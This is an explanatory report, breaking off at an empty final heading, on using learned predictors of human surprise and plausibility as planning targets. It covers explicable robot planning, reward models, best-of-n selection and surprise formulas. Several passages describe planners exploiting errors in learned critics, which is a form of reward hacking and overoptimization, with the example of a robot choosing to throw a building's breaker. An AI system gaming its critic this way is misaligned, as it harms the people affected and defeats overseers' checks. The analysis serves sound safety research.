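# Learned models of human surprise as planning targets, and how planners exploit them

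## Planning with a prediction of human judgment

In automated planning, a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. Some planning systems also use a learned model of human judgment, which estimates how sensible or surprising a plan would look to people. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, motivate the idea with the example of a robot ordered to darken a room. The robot can lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may well be the easiest option, but the person who gave the order may not know about the trouble and would see only a robot breaking bulbs.

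A *planner* is a procedure that compares courses of action and picks one. Planners include classical search algorithms, programs that sample many candidates and keep the best, and trained policies (networks that map a situation directly to an action). *Cost* is whatever the planner is designed to keep low, such as energy, time or the number of steps. The robot in the example doesn't protect the bulbs because its cost function includes neither glass on the floor nor what people expect.

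The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed is a second term. Their robot looks for the plan π that minimizes

$$cost(\pi) + \alpha \cdot dist(\pi, \pi^*)$$

where π* is the plan that the person anticipates, *dist* measures how far apart the two plans are, and α sets how much the difference matters. With α large enough, the bulbs survive. The catch is that π* exists only in somebody's head. So Zhang and colleagues collected people's interpretations of robot plans and trained a model to estimate the distance term from them. (Their name for a plan that fits the observer's expectations is *explicable*.)

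That estimate is a *proxy*, the score that the planner optimizes. The *target* is what the score should stand for, in this case *real plausibility*, or how sensible people actually find the plan when they see it. A *surprise predictor* is a model trained to predict whether people would find behavior surprising. Its score for how sensible a plan would look is *predicted plausibility*, which is high when predicted surprise is low. Predicted and real plausibility may agree very well on the plans that people labeled. But planners readily produce plans that nobody has labeled, and whether the two agree on those has to be tested.

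### Objective, heuristic, filter

A planner can use predicted plausibility in different ways, and an error in the predictor causes different problems in each. Suppose the robot has a fourth option, throwing the main breaker, which darkens the room but also shuts off the freezer and every computer on the floor. Suppose also that the predictor's training data contain many examples of robots flipping switches, all harmless, so it rates the breaker nearly as plausible as the light switch. The numbers below are illustrative.

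| Plan | Cost | Predicted plausibility | Cost + 10 × (1 − plausibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the blinds | 6 | 0.95 | 6.5 |
| Switch off the lights | 5 | 0.97 | 5.3 |
| Throw the main breaker | 3 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| Break the bulbs | 2 | 0.05 | 11.5 |

An *objective* is the quantity that the planner tries to make as good as possible. With the last column as the objective, the robot throws the breaker. The predictor was right about the bulbs and about the blinds and the lights, but its one mistake determined which plan the robot chose. An objective also sets no score that counts as good enough. Every extra hundredth of predicted plausibility is worth a tenth of a unit of cost here, so a planner that can vary its plans in thousands of small ways (approach from the left, carry a toolbox, pause at the door) gains from any variation that raises the prediction, whether or not a person would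 find the plan more plausible.

A *heuristic* is a score that tells a search which partial plans to extend first. How much its errors matter depends on when the search stops. A search that eventually examines all four plans and returns the lowest-cost one will break the bulbs whatever the predictor's output, because the prediction only affects the order in which plans are examined. A search that follows the most plausible option first and stops at the first complete plan will switch off the lights, and the heuristic has then more or less become the objective. The planner that Zhang and colleagues built is closer to this second kind, since it blends the predicted scores with an estimate of the remaining cost and returns the first plan that reaches the goal. They also tested a simpler method, in which the robot generates a set of candidate plans and selects the one with the best predicted score.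 There the score is plainly the objective, though the robot can only choose among the candidates it generated.

A *filter* rejects every plan that scores below a threshold and leaves the choice among the rest to another criterion. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter rejects breaking the bulbs, and the remaining plan that takes the least effort is again the breaker. At 0.92 it rejects the breaker too, and the robot switches off the lights. A plan that scores 0.99 has no advantage over one that scores 0.93, because both pass. The planner therefore favors low-effort plans, including those that pass by mistake. A few false passes matter little if most low-effort plans are fine, but if most resemble breaking the bulbs, a planner that minimizes effort will return one of the false passes.

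Language-model systems use scoring models in the same ways. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using them to rank finished answers and keep the top one, to prune low-scoring branches while a system is still reasoning, and to flag an answer if any part of it scores below a threshold. These models and surprise predictors are both *learned critics*, meaning trained models that score behavior. Direct experiments on surprise predictors are few and small, so much of what is known about optimizing against them comes from better-studied learned critics. Those findings plausibly carry over because the mathematics is the same, but applying them to surprise predictors is an inference each time.

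### Learning a judgment from labels and from comparisons

The direct way to build a critic is to show people one piece of behavior at a time and record their verdict. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people went through a plan action by action and named the task that each action seemed to serve. An action they could not label counted as inexplicable. With yes-or-no labels, the model outputs a probability *p* that people would call the plan sensible, and the training loss is −log *p* if they did and −log(1 − *p*) if they did not. If the model is well calibrated, people would accept about 97 out of 100 plans that it scores at 0.97.

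The alternative is to ask people which of two pieces of behavior is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the one they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. For some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for training. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a model that scores behavior numerically based on human comparisons or ratings, and then trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward.

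Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each item a hidden score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If switching off the lights scores 2.0 and lowering the blinds scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, that a person prefers switching off the lights. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely. The penalty is −log 0.82, about 0.20, if the person chose to switch off the lights, and −log 0.18, about 1.70, if they chose to lower the blinds. In the second case, the next adjustment pushes the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between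 two players' ratings predicts who wins.

They also corrected for human error. The uncorrected formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better, but people's error rate does not fall to zero however obvious the case. So the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This correction lowers the 0.82 above to 0.79 and limits predicted agreement to 95%, however large the gap in scores.

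This formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. That is harmless for ranking plans, though a terrible plan can still rank first if the others are worse. It is awkward for filtering them, because a threshold on a Bradley-Terry score means nothing until someone fixes the zero point, for instance by finding out which scores correspond to plans that people would accept when judging each one by itself.

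Bradley-Terry remains the default for reward models, according to Lambert, and it is also used in robotics. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model for a simulated robot arm that learns either from pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula, or from whole groups, using the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The labels come from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, so the reward model predicts another model's labels and is one step further from human judgment.

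### Best-of-n sampling and policy training

The simplest way to optimize against a critic is *best-of-n sampling*. A generator, called the reference policy, produces n candidates, the critic scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no retraining. Increasing n increases the *optimization pressure*, or how strongly the planner selects on the proxy.

To express how far this selection moves behavior away from what the generator would have done on its own, researchers use *KL divergence*. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

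$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and it equals zero when the two are identical. If a robot used to pick among four plans at random and now always picks the same one, the divergence is log 4, about 1.39. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

For best-of-n the standard expression is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The expression above follows from describing each candidate by the fraction *u* of the generator's output that it outscores. For a single random candidate, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner among n, the density is n·u^(n−1), which is weighted toward 1, and the average of the logarithm of that density is the expression. With n = 10 it gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and with n = 1000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. A hundred times as much sampling therefore adds only about 4.5 nats, and each further nat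 takes more additional samples than the last. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took n to 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers have quoted as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples, but it can be badly off when there are few options. In their counterexample, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. Similarly, if the room-darkening robot samples from four equally likely plans, best-of-1000 amounts to 1.39 nats of change, while the formula gives 5.91. The formula best describes planners with a very large space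 of possible behavior, which also have the most room to find something odd.

Sampling a thousand plans for every decision is slow, and the other common approach pays the price once, in training. *Policy training* adjusts the generator itself until it produces high-scoring behavior at the first attempt. Left alone, this process can drift a very long way from the starting point, so the usual objective subtracts a charge for distance:

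$$\text{expected score} - \beta \cdot D_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{ref})$$

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the frozen starting policy, and β is the penalty per nat. The optimal policy multiplies the probability that the starting policy gave each plan by e^(r/β), where *r* is the plan's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting policy chooses equally often between the two plans from before, which scored 2.0 and 0.5. The trained policy then chooses the higher-scoring plan 82% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it chooses the lower-scoring plan about once in three million decisions, even though the gap in scores corresponded to two people in ten disagreeing with the ranking.

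This *KL penalty* is the most popular restraint in language-model training as of 2026, according to Lambert. It penalizes behavior that the starting policy would rarely have produced. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the critic is right about that behavior, so a good plan is penalized as much as an equally unusual bad one. In language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect on behavior, and they advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

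### Goodhart's law

Best-of-n and policy training both reliably raise the critic's score, because that score is all they optimize. The standard warning about what happens to the target as the score rises is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In that sentence, "target" means the thing people aim at, which this report calls the proxy. Lambert credits this wording to Hoskin in 1996, in *Lecture 9* of a course on the same material. Goodhart's own version, from a 1984 work on British monetary policy, was about statistical regularities that collapse once people use them for control.

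The adage gives no rates, so a robot designer cannot use it to determine whether best-of-10 is safe and best-of-1000 is not, or at what point more selection starts to make the real result worse, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. Mild selection often does help, which is why people use critics. But critics are usually judged by their accuracy on held-out examples, which are typically behavior that no planner picked for its score. Suppose a surprise predictor is right about 98 in 100 plans of that kind, and a planner then searches a thousand new plans and returns the one that the predictor rates highest. We cannot infer from the predictor's accuracy on the held-out plans how often it is right about a plan selected this way.

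## What human surprise is and how models predict it

To get the number that a surprise predictor should predict, researchers can ask people how surprised they are, or build a model of what people expect and calculate surprise from its probabilities. Most work on predicting surprise uses the second method and then compares the result with people's answers. The three usual formulas for calculating surprise can give very different scores to the same event.

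### Three formulas

Suppose that the person who told the robot to darken the room expects the four plans with these (illustrative) probabilities:

| Plan | Probability | Surprisal | Residual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the lights | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Lower the blinds | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Throw the main breaker | 0.08 | 2.53 | 2.01 |
| Break the bulbs | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.40 |

*Surprisal*, or Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability:

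$$S(x) = -\log P(x)$$

A certain outcome scores zero, and the score grows without limit as the probability shrinks. But surprisal is 0.51 even for switching off the lights, which is exactly what the person most expected. Researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo consider this a defect. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, point to experiments from 2004 in which the most expected outcome did not surprise people at all. They propose *residual information*, which compares the outcome with the likeliest alternative:

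$$R(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

Lowering the blinds is half as likely as switching off the lights, so it scores log 2, or 0.69. The ratio also helps with continuous quantities such as a car's position. Calculating the surprisal of a position requires dividing the road into bins, and halving the bin width adds about 0.69 to every score. With residual information, the bin width cancels out of the ratio.

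*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs. If M stands for the hypotheses that the observer is considering and D for what the observer sees, it is the KL divergence between the beliefs afterwards and the beliefs before:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(M|D) \,\|\, P(M)\big)$$

Suppose the person thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot works properly and a 10% chance that it is faulty. A working robot would break the bulbs 1% of the time and a faulty one 11% of the time, which, weighted by those beliefs, gives the 2% in the table. Once the bulbs are broken, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 55%, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.55 × log 5.5 + 0.45 × log 0.5, or about 0.63. If both kinds of robot switch off the lights equally often, seeing the lights go off doesn't change the person's beliefs about a fault, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Conventions vary.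 *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) takes the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives 0.45 for the bulbs, and combines it with surprisal in a single measure that also depends on how confident the observer was.

### Explanations and patterns

Foster and Keane (2015), in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, argue that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. For example, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's. Everyone knew that Thatcher was old and in declining health, but Jackson's death was hard to explain for anyone who had not heard about his injuries and self-medication. Across eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people found it. Partial explanations lowered surprise, and having to find several explanations instead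 of one raised it. On this account, someone who knows that the robot has trouble moving around would be less surprised by the broken bulbs than someone who doesn't.

For Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, surprise is a sign that the observer's whole model of the situation has broken down. The clue, they suggest, is a pattern where the model predicts only noise. They measure it as *randomness deficiency*:

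$$d(x|P) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)} - C(x|P)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to record the outcome if the model is right. The second is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the outcome, given access to the model's probabilities. Any particular run of 30 fair coin flips has a probability of 2^−30, so the first term is 30 bits. For a jumbled run, the shortest program is about as long as the run itself, so the deficiency is near zero. A much shorter program can print thirty tails in a row. If that program is 18 bits long, the deficiency is 12 bits.

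No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Maguire and colleagues wrote a rough compressor for lottery numbers, based on the gaps between them. They showed 130 students two lists of five lottery lines. One line in each list came from a real ticket with randomly picked numbers, and a program had generated the other four to be more compressible. The students picked out the real ticket 64% of the time in one list and 66% in the other, where guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that people notice such patterns and reason from them, but weaker evidence about surprise, because the students ranked the lines by how likely each was to be the real ticket, and the researchers deliberately never mentioned surprise.

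### Four hard cases

A television with no signal shows random dots. If there are 1,000 dots, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 693 nats, about 177 times the score for breaking the bulbs. Nobody is amazed by each new frame, so surprisal is a very poor measure of human surprise here. Bayesian surprise is zero for a viewer who already knows that the dots are random, and randomness deficiency is close to zero. Residual information is also zero, but only because all frames are equally likely. If each dot were black with probability 0.6, the most likely frame would be completely black and have zero residual information, although it would surely surprise a viewer. A typical frame, with 400 white dots, would score 400 × log 1.5, or about 162.

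The two formulas that use only an outcome's probability cannot distinguish a patterned lottery draw from a jumbled one. In the Irish lottery that Maguire and colleagues used, a draw consists of six numbers out of 45, so there are 8,145,060 possible draws. Each has a surprisal of 15.9 nats and a residual information of zero, whether it is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or a jumbled draw. But people react differently to the two kinds of draw. When the Bulgarian lottery produced the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009, there was an investigation even though officials insisted that manipulation was impossible. Randomness deficiency does separate patterned draws from jumbled ones, because the rough compressor needs only 12 bits for 1 to 6, while a random draw takes 23 bits to record.

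Bayesian surprise can match people's surprise at the lottery draw if the observer already has a suspicion to update. If someone thinks there is one chance in a million that the machine is rigged, and that a rigged machine would produce 1 to 6 one time in a hundred, the draw raises their suspicion to about 7.5%, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.77 nats. For an observer who has never considered rigging, it is zero. Maguire and colleagues make the same point with a brick that comes through the window, which surprises people because they had no such hypothesis in mind. They also describe a cloud shaped like a dog, which is striking, but Bayesian surprise is low because the person who sees it dismisses it as a fluke and changes no beliefs.

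A robot with two equally good routes to a door can take either without surprising anyone, but each has a surprisal of 0.69. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, observe that this problem is worst in open spaces with many good paths. They tried an alternative, log(1 + P_max − P), where P_max is the probability of the most likely action. Like residual information, it is zero for any action tied for most likely. In their tests on 687 paths that people took through small mazes, the choice of measure made little difference to which model of the walker performed best.

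The choice between surprisal and residual information could matter much more to a planner. For options in the same situation, residual information is surprisal minus a constant, so the two measures rank the options identically. Their rankings can differ when a planner adds up scores over many steps. For example, a robot might be able to cross an open floor in ten steps. At the first step, two moves are equally good, with a probability of 0.45 each, and the remaining 0.1 goes to a pointless detour through a corridor. Each later step on the open floor offers two moves at 0.5 each. Crossing the floor then has a total surprisal of 7.0. If the detour takes twelve steps and every step in the corridor is 95% predictable, its total is only 2.9, so a planner that minimizes surprisal takes the detour. With residual information, the floor scores zero and the detour 1.5, so a planner that minimizes it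 crosses the floor.

The Bayesian surprise of the two routes depends on what the observer's beliefs are about. If they are about whether the robot is faulty, seeing it take the left route doesn't change them, so the score is zero. But if they are about where the robot is going, they shift from 50–50 to certainty, and the score is 0.69 again. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues encountered this problem in highway driving. When a car drives along with its turn signal on, it may be about to change lanes or the driver may have forgotten the signal, and neither outcome would surprise anyone. They designed a measure called Antithesis that counts only increases in the probability of outcomes that had been unexpected, so learning which of two expected things has happened doesn't raise the score.

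The last case is a brilliant but unfamiliar move, such as a queen sacrifice in chess that wins the game twenty moves later. An expert who gave it a 1% chance is surprised, and all three formulas can register that. A beginner who finds all 40 legal moves about equally likely is not surprised. Residual information correctly gives zero for the beginner, while surprisal gives 3.69. Both formulas are wrong about the beginner if the probabilities come from expert games, as they would in a model trained on chess records. Foster and Keane retell a similar example about American football, in which a novice watches a player punt on third down and is surprised only after a knowledgeable friend explains what happened. This is a little awkward for a theory on which explanations usually reduce surprise. Presumably the novice first learns from the friend that the punt needs explaining.

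Bayesian surprise also handles brilliance poorly because it doesn't distinguish favorable changes in belief from unfavorable ones. If the sacrifice raises the expert's belief that the player has seen something deep from 10% to 55%, the score is 0.63, the same as for concluding that the robot is probably broken. A planner that keeps this score low will therefore avoid brilliant moves as well as apparent malfunctions.

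### Disapproval, harm and impossibility

People can be surprised by things they welcome. A traffic service for Seattle drivers, described below, flagged surprises such as an empty highway at rush hour, which few drivers would have disapproved of. Surprise is also separate from harm. Thatcher's death was a loss that surprised few people. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a pedestrian unexpectedly crosses the road in a nearby park, which makes no difference to a driver on the highway.

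An event can be physically impossible without being very surprising to people. In *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2020) showed people animations of various physical violations. In one, an object moves out and back at one side of a wide screen, then immediately does so at the other side. The screen drops to reveal only one object, which could not have crossed that fast without teleporting or an extreme change of speed. People rated this scene the least surprising of all the violations in the study, though more surprising than matched scenes in which nothing odd happened.

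### How well models predict people's surprise

Most of the models in the studies below were not trained on surprise ratings. They predict traffic, moving objects, agents or text, and researchers use their prediction errors as a proxy for human surprise. In all of these studies, researchers designed, recorded or generated the material. No planner had searched for behavior that the model would score as unsurprising, so the results cover only the easier case, where the behavior was not optimized against the model.

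*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2012) describes an early learned model of what would surprise people. It was built at Microsoft for a service that forecast traffic at 22 bottlenecks on Seattle's highways and had more than 2,500 users. A simple statistical model represented commuters' expectations by how often each bottleneck was jammed in each 15-minute slot of the week, adjusted for weather and holidays. Any traffic state with a probability of 0.10 or less under this model counted as a surprise. A second model, trained on much more information, forecast these surprises 30 minutes ahead. For many of the bottlenecks, it predicted about half of them, with a false positive rate of about 0.05. The system therefore modeled drivers' expectations separately from its own forecasts, a distinction that later work often blurs. However, Horvitz and colleagues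 never asked drivers whether they were surprised, so these accuracy figures measure how well the second model predicted events that met the 0.10 threshold.

**Physical scenes.** *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compared a model called ADEPT with people. ADEPT converts each video frame into rough shapes, simulates where they should go next and calculates the surprisal of what appears. Its score for a video is the highest surprisal at any moment. The researchers adapted eight scenarios from research on infants, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and matched each with controls in which nothing impossible happens. Of the models tested, only ADEPT distinguished violations from controls better than chance in all eight scenarios, and its success rate was similar to people's. The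 other models were networks with no explicit representation of objects.

The 2020 follow-up measured surprise in three ways. Sixty people rated whole videos from 0 to 100, another sixty pressed a key whenever something surprised them, and 95 chose explanations from a list. The three human measures correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.96, but much of that agreement came from the difference between violations and controls. Among violations alone, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.82. To predict the key presses, Smith and colleagues counted a surprise whenever ADEPT's signal crossed a threshold, then added 959 milliseconds for human reaction time. They fitted both the threshold and the delay to the human data. The predicted times were roughly right in many scenarios, but in some, ADEPT missed a surprise that people reported or registered one too early.

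The study also found that people's surprise changes after the fact. In one scene, a screen swings back through the space where an object stands, then swings forward to show the object still there. People noted more than one surprise in 56% of responses while watching, but in only 23% when they explained the scene afterwards. Anyone collecting labels for a surprise predictor therefore has to choose between surprise in the moment and surprise on reflection, and a robot's owner might care about either.

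*Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged a simulated agent's actions, is the closest match to a person watching a robot. It builds on *AGENT* (2021), a set of paired test videos in which an agent acts either as its earlier behavior suggests or against it. People's average ratings ranked every surprising video above its expected counterpart, while a single observer ranked 82% to 97% of the pairs correctly, depending on the type of test. The 2024 study added cases where the agent cannot see everything. If the agent picks an object while a barrier hides the alternative, people learn little about its preference and are less surprised when it later picks the other object.

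Their model, POPKI, infers what the agent wants, sees and knows by simulating how the agent would plan in each case. The researchers had 84 people judge 48 videos, with ten ratings per video. POPKI's differences in surprise between the two videos of a pair correlated with people's at 0.85. A neural network trained on 360 examples reached only 0.38 and rated the expected video as more surprising in 41.7% of the pairs. The same type of network had done well on the original tests, but a small change in what the agent could see was enough to make it fail. The 0.85 also calls for some caution. POPKI was given the exact objects and positions rather than having to infer them from the video, and the researchers set one of its parameters by hand to match the data. Their method of scaling scores also gave POPKI nearly the same difference on two of the three types of trial, so much of the correlation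 probably comes from distinguishing the third type from those two.

**Road traffic.** Dinparastdjadid and colleagues calculated surprise from a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. They applied four measures to two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked hard during a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero for more of the time than Bayesian surprise, as intended. But they chose both events because they already considered them surprising, and they collected no ratings from drivers. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver adds up residual information over time and makes a new plan when the total crosses a threshold. After tuning, it closely reproduced when and how people brake and swerve, including in a third scenario they had not tuned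 it for. This makes accumulated surprise a plausible trigger for human reactions, but it doesn't show how surprised the drivers felt.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, had the language model Llama-3.1-8B continue two stories from every point in the text. They scored surprise by how much the model's internal representation of its own continuations differed from that of the real text. Two groups of 30 listeners, one for each story, moved a slider as their surprise changed. With 20-word continuations, the model's score had a correlation with the listeners' ratings of 0.38 for one story and 0.69 for the other. With one-word continuations, the correlation was still 0.38 for the first story but −0.46 for the second, so predicting less far ahead reversed the relationship in the second story, and the score tended to be higher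 for events that surprised listeners less.

Newer and larger models have not removed these problems. The review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) reports that surprisal differs substantially between language models, and that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better. One can also ask a language model to rate surprise directly instead of calculating it with a formula. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), three people and the model Opus 5 rated how surprising passages of generated text were. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of between 0.40 and 0.50 with each person's ratings, and 0.58 with the average of the three. The people's correlations with one another ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. The 0.58 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose passages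 that covered the whole range of the model's scores.

A model can also reach the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the surprising event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested video models on pairs of possible and impossible scenes, comparing the prediction error over the whole picture with the error at the place and time of the violation. For one model early in training, the two measures gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The whole-picture error gave the right verdict on 66 pairs, which is worse than guessing. In 19 of those 66, the error at the violation was lower for the impossible scene, so the right verdict came from errors elsewhere in the picture. By the end of training, the two verdicts agreed on about 89% of the pairs, whether right or wrong. The study included no human ratings.

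## Search guided by predicted surprise

The objective that Zhang and colleagues proposed adds α times the distance from the expected plan to the plan's cost, and somebody has to choose α. Suppose that each plan's distance is one minus its predicted plausibility in the earlier room-darkening table: 0.03 for the lights, 0.05 for the blinds, 0.10 for the main breaker and 0.95 for the bulbs. The totals for three values of α are:

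| Plan | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the blinds | 6.05 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Switch off the lights | 5.03 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Throw the main breaker | 3.10 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Break the bulbs | 2.95 | 11.5 | 40.0 |

The robot breaks the bulbs when α is below about 1.2, throws the breaker when α is between about 1.2 and 28.6, and switches off the lights when α is higher. If the predictor had given the breaker a plausibility of 0.30, which is probably nearer to what the people on that floor would think, the robot would have switched directly from the bulbs to the lights at an α of about 3.3. A larger α makes the planner rely more on the predictor, including its mistakes, so a large α helps here only because the predictor still rates the lights a little above the breaker. If it had rated the breaker at 0.98, the robot would have thrown the breaker no matter how far the designer raised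 α.

### Labeling actions with tasks

To estimate the distance, Zhang and colleagues assumed that people make sense of a plan by sorting its actions into tasks. In their example, an observer knows that a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. The rover drives to a nearby resource and loads it, and the observer labels both actions as collecting. The observer now expects the rover to head for the storage area, but it drives toward one of the two locations instead. The observer can still label this as observing. Then the rover drives back to where it just was. No task explains this, so the observer gives the action an empty label.

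*Explicability* is the share of actions that have a task label, here three out of four, or 0.75. The third action counts in full even though the observer didn't expect it. A surprising action therefore doesn't lower the score if the observer can explain it immediately, which makes explicability closer to Foster and Keane's account of surprise than to surprisal. *Predictability* uses a second label, the observer's prediction of the next task, and is roughly the share of steps at which that prediction is right, so the unexpected trip lowers it.

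*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes how a planner can also optimize predictability directly. The robot picks a plan whose first few steps make the rest easy to guess, assuming that people find efficient continuations exponentially more likely. If the lowest-cost plan leaves two continuations after its first step, with costs of 9.0 and 9.2, the observer gives the right one a probability of only 0.55. A different first step might leave continuations that cost 10 and 14, which raises the probability to 0.98. The robot chooses this second plan despite its higher cost. In user studies that Dragan summarizes, people seemed to find it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way. But the score depends only on how the continuations compare with one another, so unless the designer adds a cost term, a robot can choose a plan with an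 extremely high cost because its first steps leave only one sensible way to finish.

Zhang and colleagues used a *conditional random field* to predict labels for plans that nobody had seen. This statistical model labels a whole sequence at once, scoring each possible sequence of labels by multiplying many factors together. In the simple chain-shaped version they used, each factor links an action's label either to the label next to it or to the action's features, which were its name and the state of the world after it. The chain does not directly link observations from different steps, which is a problem because driving back and forth is what makes the rover hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues expected a more general random field to do better.

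The predicted labels then guide a version of FastForward (FF), a planner that estimates how far away the goal is by solving a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. For every possible next action, the planner uses this simplified problem to draft the remaining steps and appends them to the steps already chosen. The random field labels the combined plan, and the planner merges the resulting scores with the estimated distance to the goal and continues from the most promising state. When it finds an improvement, it discards the alternatives.

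Zhang and colleagues leave the way of merging the scores open. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, give a formula. With *k* steps taken, *m* steps in the draft of the rest, and a predicted explicability *F* for the whole, the estimate of the remaining cost is

$$h = (1 - F)\,(k + m)\,m + m$$

With four steps taken and six to go, *h* is 6 if every action makes sense and 18 if *F* is 0.8. With nine steps taken and one to go, those values are 1 and 3. Once the plan is complete, *m* is zero and the penalty disappears, so the search compares finished plans only by cost. The prediction postpones partial plans that look odd, which may let the search finish a better-looking one first.

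Zakershahrak and Zhang applied this to a simulated rescue in which a person directs a robot through a damaged building. On four test problems, the new planner's plans had an explicability of 0.820, compared with 0.672 for ordinary FF and 0.811 for plans that people made themselves. The new planner and FF tied on two of the four problems. Zakershahrak and Zhang counted all of the human teammate's actions in the new planner's plans as explicable, which they concede is debatable.

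### Rovers and block towers

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method in simulation, using a rule in place of human observers. The rovers had destinations hidden from the observer, and the rule labeled an action inexplicable if it brought the rover no closer to the known goal. After training on 1,000 labeled plans, the model generally predicted scores between 50% and 150% of the true ones. A plan with a true score of 0.6 could therefore be predicted at 0.3 or 0.9, though Zhang and colleagues call this performance effective.

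Even this rough predictor helped in choosing among 20 candidate plans. The plan with the best predicted explicability had a significantly higher true score than a randomly chosen one, except when the plans had at most one hidden destination. This is best-of-20 sampling, or at most 2.05 nats of selection. The chosen plans' true scores tended to fall as the number of hidden destinations rose to six, partly because the training plans had never contained more than three.

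The full planner's plans scored higher but were longer. Zhang and colleagues report an increase in length of about 10%, but the average plan lengths they list for six trials give an increase of about 6.5%, with individual trials between 0.4% and 11.6%. They kept only problems on which FF's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85, so the comparison leaves out the cases where ordinary planning already did well.

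In the study with people, a physical robot built towers from blocks. Heavy blocks had a higher action cost to lift but looked the same as light ones, and only the robot could tell them apart, using their markers. The researchers wrote and labeled plans for 23 towers by hand, then renamed the blocks in many ways to get about 15,000 training examples. Thirteen people watched recordings of two plans for each of eight new problems, one from the explicable planner and one from a planner that minimized total action cost. They labeled 97.3% of the explicable planner's actions as part of building the tower, compared with 77.8% of the other planner's. They also rated how comprehensible the plans were from 1 to 10, with averages of 9.65 for the explicable planner and 6.92 for the other.

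These large differences come from people's own labels, so the predictor did steer the robot toward plans that observers understood better. It is less certain how often the predictor would matter, because Zhang and colleagues chose test problems where the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the most efficient plan was also the most explicable.

The observers did not know which block was heavy, which also explains much of the result. In one test scene, the optimal plan stacks two light blocks on top of the heavy one, while the explicable plan has the robot do extra work by moving the heavy block, to match what observers expected. They presumably would have had less trouble with the optimal plan if they had known which block was heavy.

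### Distance from an expected plan

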